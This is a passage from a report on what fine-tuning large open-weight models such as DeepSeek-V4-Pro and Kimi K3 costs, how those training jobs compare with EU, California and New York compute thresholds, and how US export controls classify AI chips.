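| 397B model, 17B active | LoRA, supervised | 50 million | Not published | 3.4 × 10^18 | $330 on Tinker |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | Full, mostly reinforcement learning | 27–53 billion for R1-Zero | 147,000 (H800) | 10^22 to 1.6 × 10^23 | $294,000 |

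R1 cost at least 17,000 times as much as Tina, mainly because it has 25 times as many active parameters and generated about a thousand times as many tokens.

### What tuning services charge

Customers of a fine-tuning service that charges per token don't need to assemble a cluster. One such service, Thinking Machines' Tinker, trains only LoRA adapters, so many customers can share one copy of a large model. The customer writes a simple script for one processor, and the service spreads the work over many GPUs (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*, 2025). Together AI, a cloud company that also rents out GPUs, offers a similar service.

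The next table gives November 2026 prices for supervised training from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* and the cheaper of the two price lists in Together AI's *Pricing*.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Tinker, per million tokens | Together, per million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | $1.46 | $0.34 | $34–146 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | $4.10 | $1.05 | $105–410 |
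| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B (17B) | $6.60 | $5.60 | $560–660 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1T (32B) | $4.84 | $15.00 | $484–1,500 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T (104B) | $32.00 | Not listed | $3,200 |

Together charges about a quarter of Tinker's price for the small dense models, while Tinker charges a third of Together's price for Kimi K2.6. However, Tinker's $4.84 price for K2.6 applies only to texts of up to 32,000 tokens. For texts of up to 128,000 tokens, it charges $15.40, slightly more than Together. Together also has minimum charges, from $4 for small models to $60 for K2.6.

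Reinforcement learning on these services costs far more than supervised fine-tuning, because the customer pays for the model to write attempts as well as for training on them. Tinker charges $25 per million tokens that Kimi K3.1 Pro writes. The job with 10,000 maths problems and 800 million tokens would cost $20,000 for writing and $25,600 for training. The total is $45,600, compared with $1,600 for the supervised version.

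For agents, the price also depends on the discount for cached input. Fireworks AI assumes in its comparison that Tinker processes the whole conversation again at full price at every step, but Tinker now charges a fifth of the normal price for cached input. At K3.1 Pro's prices, reading the prompts in the 50-step task above costs about $2 with this discount and $8.85 without it.

These prices change often. Huynh reports that in July 2026 Tinker raised its training prices by about 10% and its prices for reading and writing by about 50%, which made reinforcement learning in particular more expensive.

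At Tinker's listed prices, training R1-Zero with LoRA would cost about $210,000, the same order of magnitude as the $294,000 for all of R1 on DeepSeek's own cluster. This rough estimate multiplies R1-Zero's 27 billion tokens by $7.93 per million, Tinker's combined price for generating tokens and training on them with DeepSeek-V3.1. That model is a successor to V3 with the same number of parameters. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results, but it has not done so.

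### Renting GPUs instead

For a model that fits on one GPU, renting is much cheaper if the GPU stays busy. At Beam's price of $1.30 an hour and Huynh's speed of 14 million tokens an hour, renting costs about $0.09 per million tokens, compared with $0.44 on Tinker for Qwen3-8B. Huynh recommends renting once a GPU is busy more than 40% to 50% of the time. By his own figures, the break-even point is nearer 20%, where a rented GPU costs five times as much per token as a fully busy one, or about the same as Tinker. Huynh's higher threshold goes against Beam's commercial interest, since Beam profits when readers rent.

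Rental prices also vary a lot. Together charges $3.99 an hour for an H100 on demand and half that for one it can take back at short notice. It charges $9.29 an hour for a newer B200 on demand, while Vultr, another cloud company, advertises B200s from $3.50.

The comparison is more speculative for the largest models. Together rents a server of eight B300s, the smallest that could train adapters on Kimi K3's 4-bit weights, for about $92 an hour. If the chips reached 5% to 30% of their full speed, training on 100 million tokens would take 2 to 12 hours and cost $180 to $1,100, compared with $3,200 on Tinker for K3.1 Pro. The saving would disappear if an engineer spent a few days getting the software to work.

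### Whether a service will tune Kimi K3 or V4-Pro

Fireworks AI supports LoRA fine-tuning for Kimi K3, according to its model page, and charges for it by the token, as described in *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*. Tinker lists K3.1 Pro but not the original K3. Together AI's fine-tuning price list has no K3 model, but the company offers custom training of Kimi models on dedicated machines, including training of all the parameters.

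V4-Pro seems to be harder to tune through a hosted service. Neither Tinker nor Together lists it for fine-tuning, and in mid-2026 Fireworks AI marked fine-tuning as unsupported for the model. Tinker and Together both tune smaller DeepSeek models, and Tinker charges $4.98 per million tokens for V4.1-Flash. Someone who wants to adapt V4-Pro probably has to rent a cluster. At Together's on-demand price, training adapters on the 4-bit weights with 16 H100s would cost about $64 an hour, and LoRA at 16 bits with 48 H100s would cost about $190 an hour.

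Few providers sell full fine-tuning of models this large at a posted price. Tinker does not offer full fine-tuning for any model, and Fireworks AI has offered full-parameter reinforcement learning for Kimi K2.5 only in a private preview.

### What the dollar figures leave out

Published prices usually cover only the successful run. Wang and colleagues also report the cost of all the experiments in their paper, which they put at $798, almost 90 times the headline $9. Even that is low for a new project, because they took most of their settings from earlier work instead of searching for their own.

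Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked". He trained fairly small models on one or a few GPUs, and in one of his runs the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. A developer pays for every step of such a run and gets nothing usable. The $294,000 figure for R1 probably leaves out many such experiments.

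Data can also cost more than training. Huynh's 50 million tokens might be 12.5 million distinct tokens, each used four times. Generating those 12.5 million tokens with Kimi K3.1 Pro on Together, at $10 per million, would cost $125, nearly six times the $22 that Tinker charges for the training. Human experts would charge far more to write them. Tina avoided this cost by using free public datasets.

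Staff time usually costs more than either. At an assumed $100 an hour, a week of one engineer's time costs $4,000, more than any supervised job in the price table. For a large reinforcement learning job, the GPUs cost more than the staff time, since they can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The largest cost these figures omit is training the base model. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report puts that model's training at about $5.6 million, 19 times the figure for R1, also assuming $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier experiments. Tina depends on the same spending, because it started from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. Its $9 paid only for the last step, after earlier steps that had cost millions. Anyone who downloads the weights gets those earlier steps for free.

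## Fine-tuning compared with legal compute thresholds

Several laws place duties on developers whose models took more than a threshold amount of computation to train. Nearly all the jobs priced above fall far below these thresholds, and only reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 comes near any of them. It matters as much whether each law adds fine-tuning to the base model's computation, and whether it places the duties on the fine-tuner or on the company that released the base model.

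### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two levels. The lower one covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and mainly requires documentation and a copyright policy. The Act gives no FLOP figure for this level, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. That is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters. The figure is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is too narrow to qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the Act.

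The upper level covers models with systemic risk. Their developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The presumption at 10^25 FLOP applies to this level, and the figure is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026.

Fine-tuning by the original developer counts towards the 10^25-operation threshold, as does generating private synthetic training data, even if the developer discards the data. Evaluations and failed experiments do not count. Operations in 4-bit arithmetic count the same as those in 16-bit. Developers' estimates are allowed to be off by up to 30%.

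These rules matter for DeepSeek-V4-Pro because its pre-training took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, only 3 × 10^23 below the threshold. That margin is about twice the highest estimate for all of R1. DeepSeek could have used it up by post-training V4-Pro and generating any private data for that purpose.

Under the guidelines, an outsider who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission made this threshold relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more FLOP for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have favoured people who modify small models.

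Someone who does not know the original model's training compute has to estimate it. If that is impossible, a fixed threshold replaces the one-third rule. The threshold is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for a base model without systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for one with systemic risk.

Neither fixed threshold applies to V4-Pro, because its training compute can be calculated from the token and active parameter counts that DeepSeek has published. A third of that 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines give the same formula of six FLOP per parameter per token, but only for dense models. Using V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion total parameters instead of its 49 billion active ones would give a result 33 times too high.

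A modifier who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification, such as documenting it and summarising the new training data. If the base model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties. The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

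### California and New York

California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

The definition of a frontier developer covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. On a plain reading, someone who downloads a 10^26 FLOP model and fine-tunes it with 10^20 FLOP has a frontier model but is not a frontier developer, and so has none of the duties. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

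New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its definition of a frontier model, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, matches California's almost word for word.

*New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the first version would also have covered any model derived from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The amendment removed that clause, along with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

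### American rules that lapsed

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards that total. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

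In the same month, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that would have required licences to send some model weights abroad. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted published weights, so it would not have applied to a person who tuned a downloaded model and published the result. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

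California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have treated a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model if the tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Does fine-tuning count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | Yes, if the original developer does it | In force |
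| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Yes, if the original developer does it | In force |
| EU, modified model | One third of the original, or 3.3 × 10^22 or 3.3 × 10^24 if unknown | Only the modifier's own computation counts | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Unclear | Revoked January 2025 |
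| US export rule on weights | 10^26, closed models only | Published weights exempt | Withdrawn May 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Separate line | Vetoed September 2024 |

### Published jobs against the lines

The next table compares the jobs from the last section with three of these thresholds. The lowest, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is the point at which a fine-tuner can become a provider when the base model's compute is unknown.

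| Job | FLOP | Against 3.3 × 10^22 | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tina, 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^17 | 110,000 times below | 33 million times below | 330 million times below |
| 8B model, 50 million tokens, LoRA | 1.6 × 10^18 | 21,000 times below | 6 million times below | 63 million times below |
| 397B model, 50 million tokens, LoRA | 3.4 × 10^18 | 9,800 times below | 2.9 million times below | 29 million times below |
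| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 100 million tokens, full | 2.9 × 10^19 | 1,100 times below | 340,000 times below | 3.4 million times below |
| Kimi K3, 800 million generated tokens, LoRA | 5 × 10^20 | 67 times below | 20,000 times below | 200,000 times below |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10^22 to 1.6 × 10^23 | 3 times below to 5 times above | 60 to 1,000 times below | 600 to 10,000 times below |

The first comparison uses a threshold about 100 times too low for the V4-Pro job. The threshold that applies is a third of the compute used to train V4-Pro, and the job uses about 1/110,000 of that.

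R1 is the only job in the table that might pass any of these thresholds, but it would not have made anyone a new provider. DeepSeek did the work itself, so in the EU R1 counts as a later stage of the same model. For an outside company, the threshold would have been a third of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Pre-training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so that threshold is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 7 to 110 times R1's compute. The 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP threshold would have applied only if DeepSeek had kept its training figures secret.

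It is also unclear how much of such a job's computation would count. For base models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. In reinforcement learning, a quarter of the arithmetic goes to generating the model's attempts, and someone modifying a model could argue that this part should be left out.

### What would cross a line

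Pre-training and full fine-tuning both take six FLOP per active parameter per token, so full fine-tuning reaches the one-third threshold when it uses a third as many tokens as pre-training did, whatever the size of the model. LoRA takes less arithmetic per token, so it reaches the threshold at half as many tokens as pre-training. Reinforcement learning that trains all the parameters reaches it at a quarter as many generated tokens, if the compute used to generate them counts.

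For V4-Pro, the figures come out as follows. The times assume that H100s reach 30% of full speed, as before.

| Line | Tokens of full fine-tuning | Time on one server of eight H100s | Time on 160 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 100-million-token job) | 100 million | 3.4 hours | 10 minutes |
| 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 110 billion | 5 months | 8 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 340 billion | 16 months | 24 days |
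| One third of V4-Pro's pre-training | 11 trillion | 43 years | 2 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 340 trillion | 1,300 years | 66 years |

The single-server times reflect only the arithmetic. The job needs the memory of at least 160 H100s, so it would not fit on one server. One server of eight B300s could train adapters on the 4-bit weights, and would take about two months to reach 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Reinforcement learning would take much longer than the times in the table, because it uses only a small fraction of a chip's speed. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours would take an eight-GPU server two years.

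A hundred and ten billion tokens is about a million books. Fine-tuning on that much text would cost around $120,000 at Together's on-demand price for H100s. Plenty of companies could afford this, but few have that much useful text on one subject. Crossing the one-third threshold on V4-Pro would take 11 trillion tokens and cost about $12 million. Training at that scale is close to pre-training, and it seems right that the law should treat the result as a new model.

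The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the Commission's guidelines call the one-third rule "primarily forward-looking".

The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines leave open whether a company that fine-tunes a model several times must add together the compute from each job. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total.

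### The argument that training thresholds have loopholes

Training thresholds are based on scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more computation tend to perform better. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that several techniques let a developer get a more capable model without the computation that a threshold measures. Their paper predates the California and New York laws, so its legal analysis covers the EU and Executive Order 14110.

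Fine-tuning is the most obvious way around a compute threshold. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, then add general-purpose training that the law might not count. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning starts to raise a model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% of the original training compute. They propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold when it uses more than 15%. They accept that smaller jobs mostly refine what a model can already do, although their own examples include models that improved considerably at narrow tasks such as maths with less than 10% of the original compute.

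R1's training suggests that a 15% threshold is far too high for reinforcement learning. It used an estimated 0.3% to 5% of the FLOP that went into pre-training V3, yet DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports that the score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 39% to 80%. For V4-Pro, a 15% threshold would be 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly ten times the highest estimate for R1. A rule that counts only large amounts of fine-tuning would therefore miss probably the best-known case of fine-tuning changing what a model could do.

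Distillation also saves computation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model in this way can cut computation by up to a factor of ten, so a developer might match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP while using only 10^25. The EU does not count the computation used to train the teacher. Suppose a company has V4-Pro generate 100 million tokens and trains a 7B model on them. Generating the tokens takes 9.8 × 10^18 FLOP and the training takes 4.2 × 10^18. The EU's count for systemic risk would include both, but not the 10^25 FLOP used to train V4-Pro. If the company published the tokens, the computation used to generate them would not count either.

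A related technique, model expansion, starts training a larger model from the weights of a smaller one. This saves an estimated 20% to 76% of the training compute.

The last technique is to spend more compute on each answer, for example by having the model reason for longer or choose the best of many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute can replace about 99% of the training compute. In maths and coding, they think training compute can be cut by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but only with 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute.

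These are rough conversions from experiments designed for other purposes, and every question needs the extra compute again. Using extra compute this way matters less for a public service, which would need it for every customer, than for someone with a few valuable problems. A thousand-token answer from V4-Pro takes about 10^14 FLOP, and an H100 at full speed can do a thousand times that in less than two minutes.

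No current law counts this computation, however large the amount. The 30,000 agents in the estimate above would perform between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP a day, excluding attention, and would pass 10^25 FLOP in three and a half to ten months without any model training.

### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of thresholds can argue that thresholds were only meant as a first filter. Pistillo and Villalobos, who want to improve thresholds rather than abolish them, describe them as simple but imprecise. The European Commission also calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and the AI Act does not rely on it alone. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it does not pose such risk. The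 one-third rule is also only an indication, since the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

This is a good answer for the EU but a weaker one for California, which defines a frontier model by computation alone. The California Legislature acknowledged in the bill that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that might require further legislation.

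A second reply is that laws can add up all the computation. The EU, California and New York all do this, which closes the loophole for a developer that stops just short of the threshold and then continues training. It works less well when a different company continues the training. If V4-Pro did stop at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, an outside company could add 5 × 10^23 and bring the total past 10^25. That addition would be well below the one-third line, so by that measure the company would not be a provider, and DeepSeek would not have done the extra training.

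The third reply is that the base model was already covered, so its developer has assessed the risks and a small modification adds little. The guidelines justify the one-third rule in a similar way, on the grounds that the original developer can't foresee the effects of larger changes. But this reply holds only if the base model was above the threshold. By the estimates above, neither V3 nor Kimi K2.5 reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as V4-Pro, it took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but only a fifth of the California and New York thresholds.

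Where the base model is covered, the reply is reasonable for abilities the model already had, because its developer could have tested for them, but it is much less convincing for safeguards. Training a model to stop refusing requests may take only a small fine-tuning job, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot undo it or see that it has happened. The developer could assess this risk before release by trying such fine-tuning itself, but the FLOP thresholds do not require companies below them to do so.

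Below the one-third threshold, it is also unclear who must document a modified model. Orrick reads the guidelines as leaving this duty with the original developer, except perhaps where the modifier sells the model under its own name. It suggests that developers write reporting duties and audit rights into their licences. Such terms could cause an open-weight developer to lose its exemption from some AI Act duties, which applies only if anyone can use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission does, however, allow proportionate safety terms.

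Lawmakers are under more pressure to raise the EU's threshold than to lower it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold for modifiers, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is defined as a third of the 10^25 threshold, so it would rise too.

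### Limits proposed for an international agreement

Some proposals for international agreements set much lower limits, with a separate one for post-training. The most specific is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and would require developers to report training runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance.

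The ban on training would have prevented the training of V3 and V4-Pro. The post-training limit applies to further training of existing models. On V4-Pro, it would allow full fine-tuning on up to 340 billion tokens, or reinforcement learning with about 250 billion generated tokens. R1's post-training would have exceeded the limit only if it used its chips unusually efficiently. It more likely took a few times 10^22 FLOP, which would have been legal.

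The 10^22 threshold would be more useful for catching such work if the reporting duty also applied to post-training. R1 as a whole would exceed it on nearly any estimate, while R1-Zero alone, at 0.8 to 1.6 × 10^22, would be close to it. The reinforcement learning job on Kimi K3 is twenty times too small to reach it, and the supervised jobs are at least hundreds of times too small.

A limit could be set lower still, but it would then cover many small training runs. The 100-million-token job on V4-Pro takes only 27 H100-hours, so any limit low enough to catch it would also apply to anyone who trained a model of any kind on a single H100 for a little over a day.

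## Chips outside export controls and older chips

Unlike compute thresholds, which apply to training runs, American export controls apply to chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes them. Before a change in November 2026, sellers needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, including China, and to companies based in China or a few other countries, wherever those companies operate, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. An American or German company can buy any of the chips below without a licence.

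### How the rules measure a chip

The rules use two numbers, which the Federal Register (2025), the American government's journal of regulations, defines as follows:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per number

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip that computes in several number formats is rated by its highest TPP. Nvidia's H200 does 494.75 trillion multiply-and-add operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, which gives the same TPP. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, does 74 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368. Both chips have an area of 814 square millimetres, so the H200's density is 19.4 and the H20's is 2.9.

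A data-centre chip needs a licence if it meets any row of this table.

| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The H200 meets the criteria in the first two rows. The H20 doesn't meet the criteria in any row, and it falls 32 points short in the third. The test includes density because a buyer could otherwise combine many small, efficient chips to match a large one.

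Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, has a TPP of about 2,280 and a density of 3.6, so it would need a licence if Nvidia had sold it for data centres. Gaming cards above 4,800, such as the RTX 4090 and 5090, need a licence, though some sales qualify for an exception.

A rule in the Federal Register (2023) introduced the two-number test in October 2023. The original 2022 controls also depended on the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia made the H800 with slower links to stay outside them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the November rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to the thresholds.

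### H20 and H200 sales to China

The H20 needs an export licence despite its low performance score. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would require one for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed.

The H200 became easier to sell to China in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The seller must show that the exports will not make American customers wait longer. For each product, the total TPP shipped to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so they must first enter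 the United States for testing, where they face a 25% tariff.

In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers in China had licences for the H200 but that deliveries were negligible. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H20. If they were all H200s at $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company no longer shipped these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

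China's own policy may partly explain the halt. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. As of early December 2026, American rules still allow licences for the H200, but Nvidia is not shipping it. Kress did not name the H20, but her statement presumably covers it, since the H20 is also a licensed Hopper chip.

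### Three groups of hardware

The table sorts hardware by legal status. Prices marked "est." and all prices for used chips are rough, and the memory shortage may have raised them.

| Hardware | TPP | Memory | Bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Needs a licence** | | | | |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | $30,000–40,000 (est.) |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | $25,000–30,000 |
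| RTX PRO 6000 | 8,000 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | $8,500 in 2025 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | $12,000 (est.) |
| **New, no American licence** | | | | |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | Below 4,800 (est.) | 256 GB | 1.2 TB/s | $9,500 |
| DGX Spark | 2,000 | 128 GB | 0.27 TB/s | $6,250 with networking |
| RTX 5080 gaming card | 3,600 | 16 GB | 0.96 TB/s | $1,000 at launch |
| 12-core Xeon workstation | Below 1,000 (est.) | 384 GB | 0.3 TB/s | $10,000–15,000 (est.) |
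| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Not known |
| **Older, already in circulation** | | | | |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | $7,000–15,000 used |
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | $500–1,000 used |
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 2,280 | 24 GB | 0.94 TB/s | $700–1,000 used |

The price of the Xeon workstation includes an RTX 5090, which is above the export-control threshold, but the machine only needs a card with about 24 GB of memory, such as an RTX 3090.

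The A100 also exceeds the export-control threshold, so new shipments to China need a licence. A100s that Nvidia sold there before the controls began in October 2022 are still in use, although transferring one within China can require a licence.

Chinese buyers can get Huawei's Ascend chips without an American shipment, but American rules may still apply. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that using the chips could breach those rules, because it presumes that Huawei had them made with American technology and without a licence. Architects' Tech Alliance's *How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China's AI Chip Landscape* gives the speed in the table, 1,000 trillion FLOP per second at 8 bits. This is a TPP of 8,000, about half the H200's. Huawei announced the memory figures in 2025.

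Memory costs much less on older machines and those outside export controls than on a new H100. A used V100 costs about $25 per gigabyte, an RTX 3090 or a Mac about $35, and a DGX Spark $49, while a new H100 costs more than $300.

### Why the measure suits inference poorly

TPP measures arithmetic speed, but decode speed for a single user depends on memory bandwidth. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 but only 1.2 times the bandwidth. A 70B model at 4 bits takes 35 GB, so it could generate at most 137 tokens per second on an H200 and 114 on an H20.

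Prefill does depend on arithmetic, so the gap is wider for an agent, which keeps reading new text. The average agent step described earlier has about 6,500 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, processing the new input takes 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP, and generating the output requires reading about 24,500 GB of weights if the server handles one user at a time. The table gives the minimum time in chip-seconds, using 8-bit arithmetic.

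| Chip | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| H20 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 8.3 |

The H20 takes about 1.5 times as long, rather than the 6.7 times implied by TPP. The gap moves towards 6.7 times on a busy server, because each read of the weights serves several users. TPP is therefore a fair measure for training and large public services, but a poor one for small-scale inference.

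The measure also does not account for memory capacity. In early 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for China that was about 29% slower at arithmetic than the RTX 5090 and so scored just under 4,800. It had the same 32 GB of memory and bandwidth as the RTX 5090, and would have run a model for one user almost as fast.

### Rules that address memory

Two American measures restrict memory directly. One is a December 2024 rule that, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked kind used in accelerators, to the control list. It covers stacks that deliver more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre. The rule applies to memory sold on its own and excludes memory already packaged with a processor, so it does not limit finished accelerators, but it makes it harder for companies like Huawei to build their own. The other measure is the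 April 2025 licence requirement for the H20.

The January 2026 memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB per second determines which controlled chips can get case-by-case review, not which chips need a licence. It counts all the memory directly connected to a chip, including the cheaper kind on gaming cards. Sellers must also report the memory capacity inside the chip's package, but the rule sets no limit on it.

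Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists AMD's MI325X with a TPP of 20,800 and a memory bandwidth of 6 TB per second, just inside both limits, and 256 GB of memory. Eight of them have 2,048 GB in total, enough to hold Kimi K3 as released. Eight of Nvidia's B200s are much faster but don't have enough memory to hold it.

The November 2026 rule returns to counting TPP alone, and covers chips in data centres outside China that Chinese companies use over the internet. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. The exact figure is 758. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access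 to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the licence requirement can arise after the sale, if a data centre later starts to provide that much access using chips it already has.

### What older and weaker chips lack

Older chips cannot compute directly in the small number formats that developers now use. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, can multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations. The H100 and H200 have to expand the weights to 8 bits first. The A100 and V100 have no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so they have to expand the weights to 16 bits.

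The chip expands the weights after reading them, so they still take up only 4 bits each in memory and can be read just as fast, but the arithmetic is slower. An A100 is 1.7 times slower than an H100 for decode, in line with its lower memory bandwidth. For prefill it is about six times slower, because the A100 computes at 16 bits and the H100 at 8.

Slow links between chips are less of a problem for slow chips. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates the link speed that a mixture-of-experts model needs. For each number in a token's representation, sending the token to an expert and returning the result moves 3 bytes, and the expert does 6 × 3,072 FLOP. That is 6,144 FLOP per byte, so 1 GB per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOP per second of computation. A faster link than that does not help, as long as the software sends data for one group of experts while it computes another.

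At this ratio, an H100 computing at 8 bits needs about 320 GB per second and an A100 computing at 16 bits needs about 50. The links inside a server are fast enough for both. Between servers, a typical network gives each H100 about 50 GB per second, a sixth of what it needs, and each A100 about 25, or half. An RTX 3090, also computing at 16 bits, needs about 23 GB per second, less than the 32 it gets from an ordinary motherboard slot. The ratio also applies to Kimi K3, because its experts have the same inner width of 3,072.

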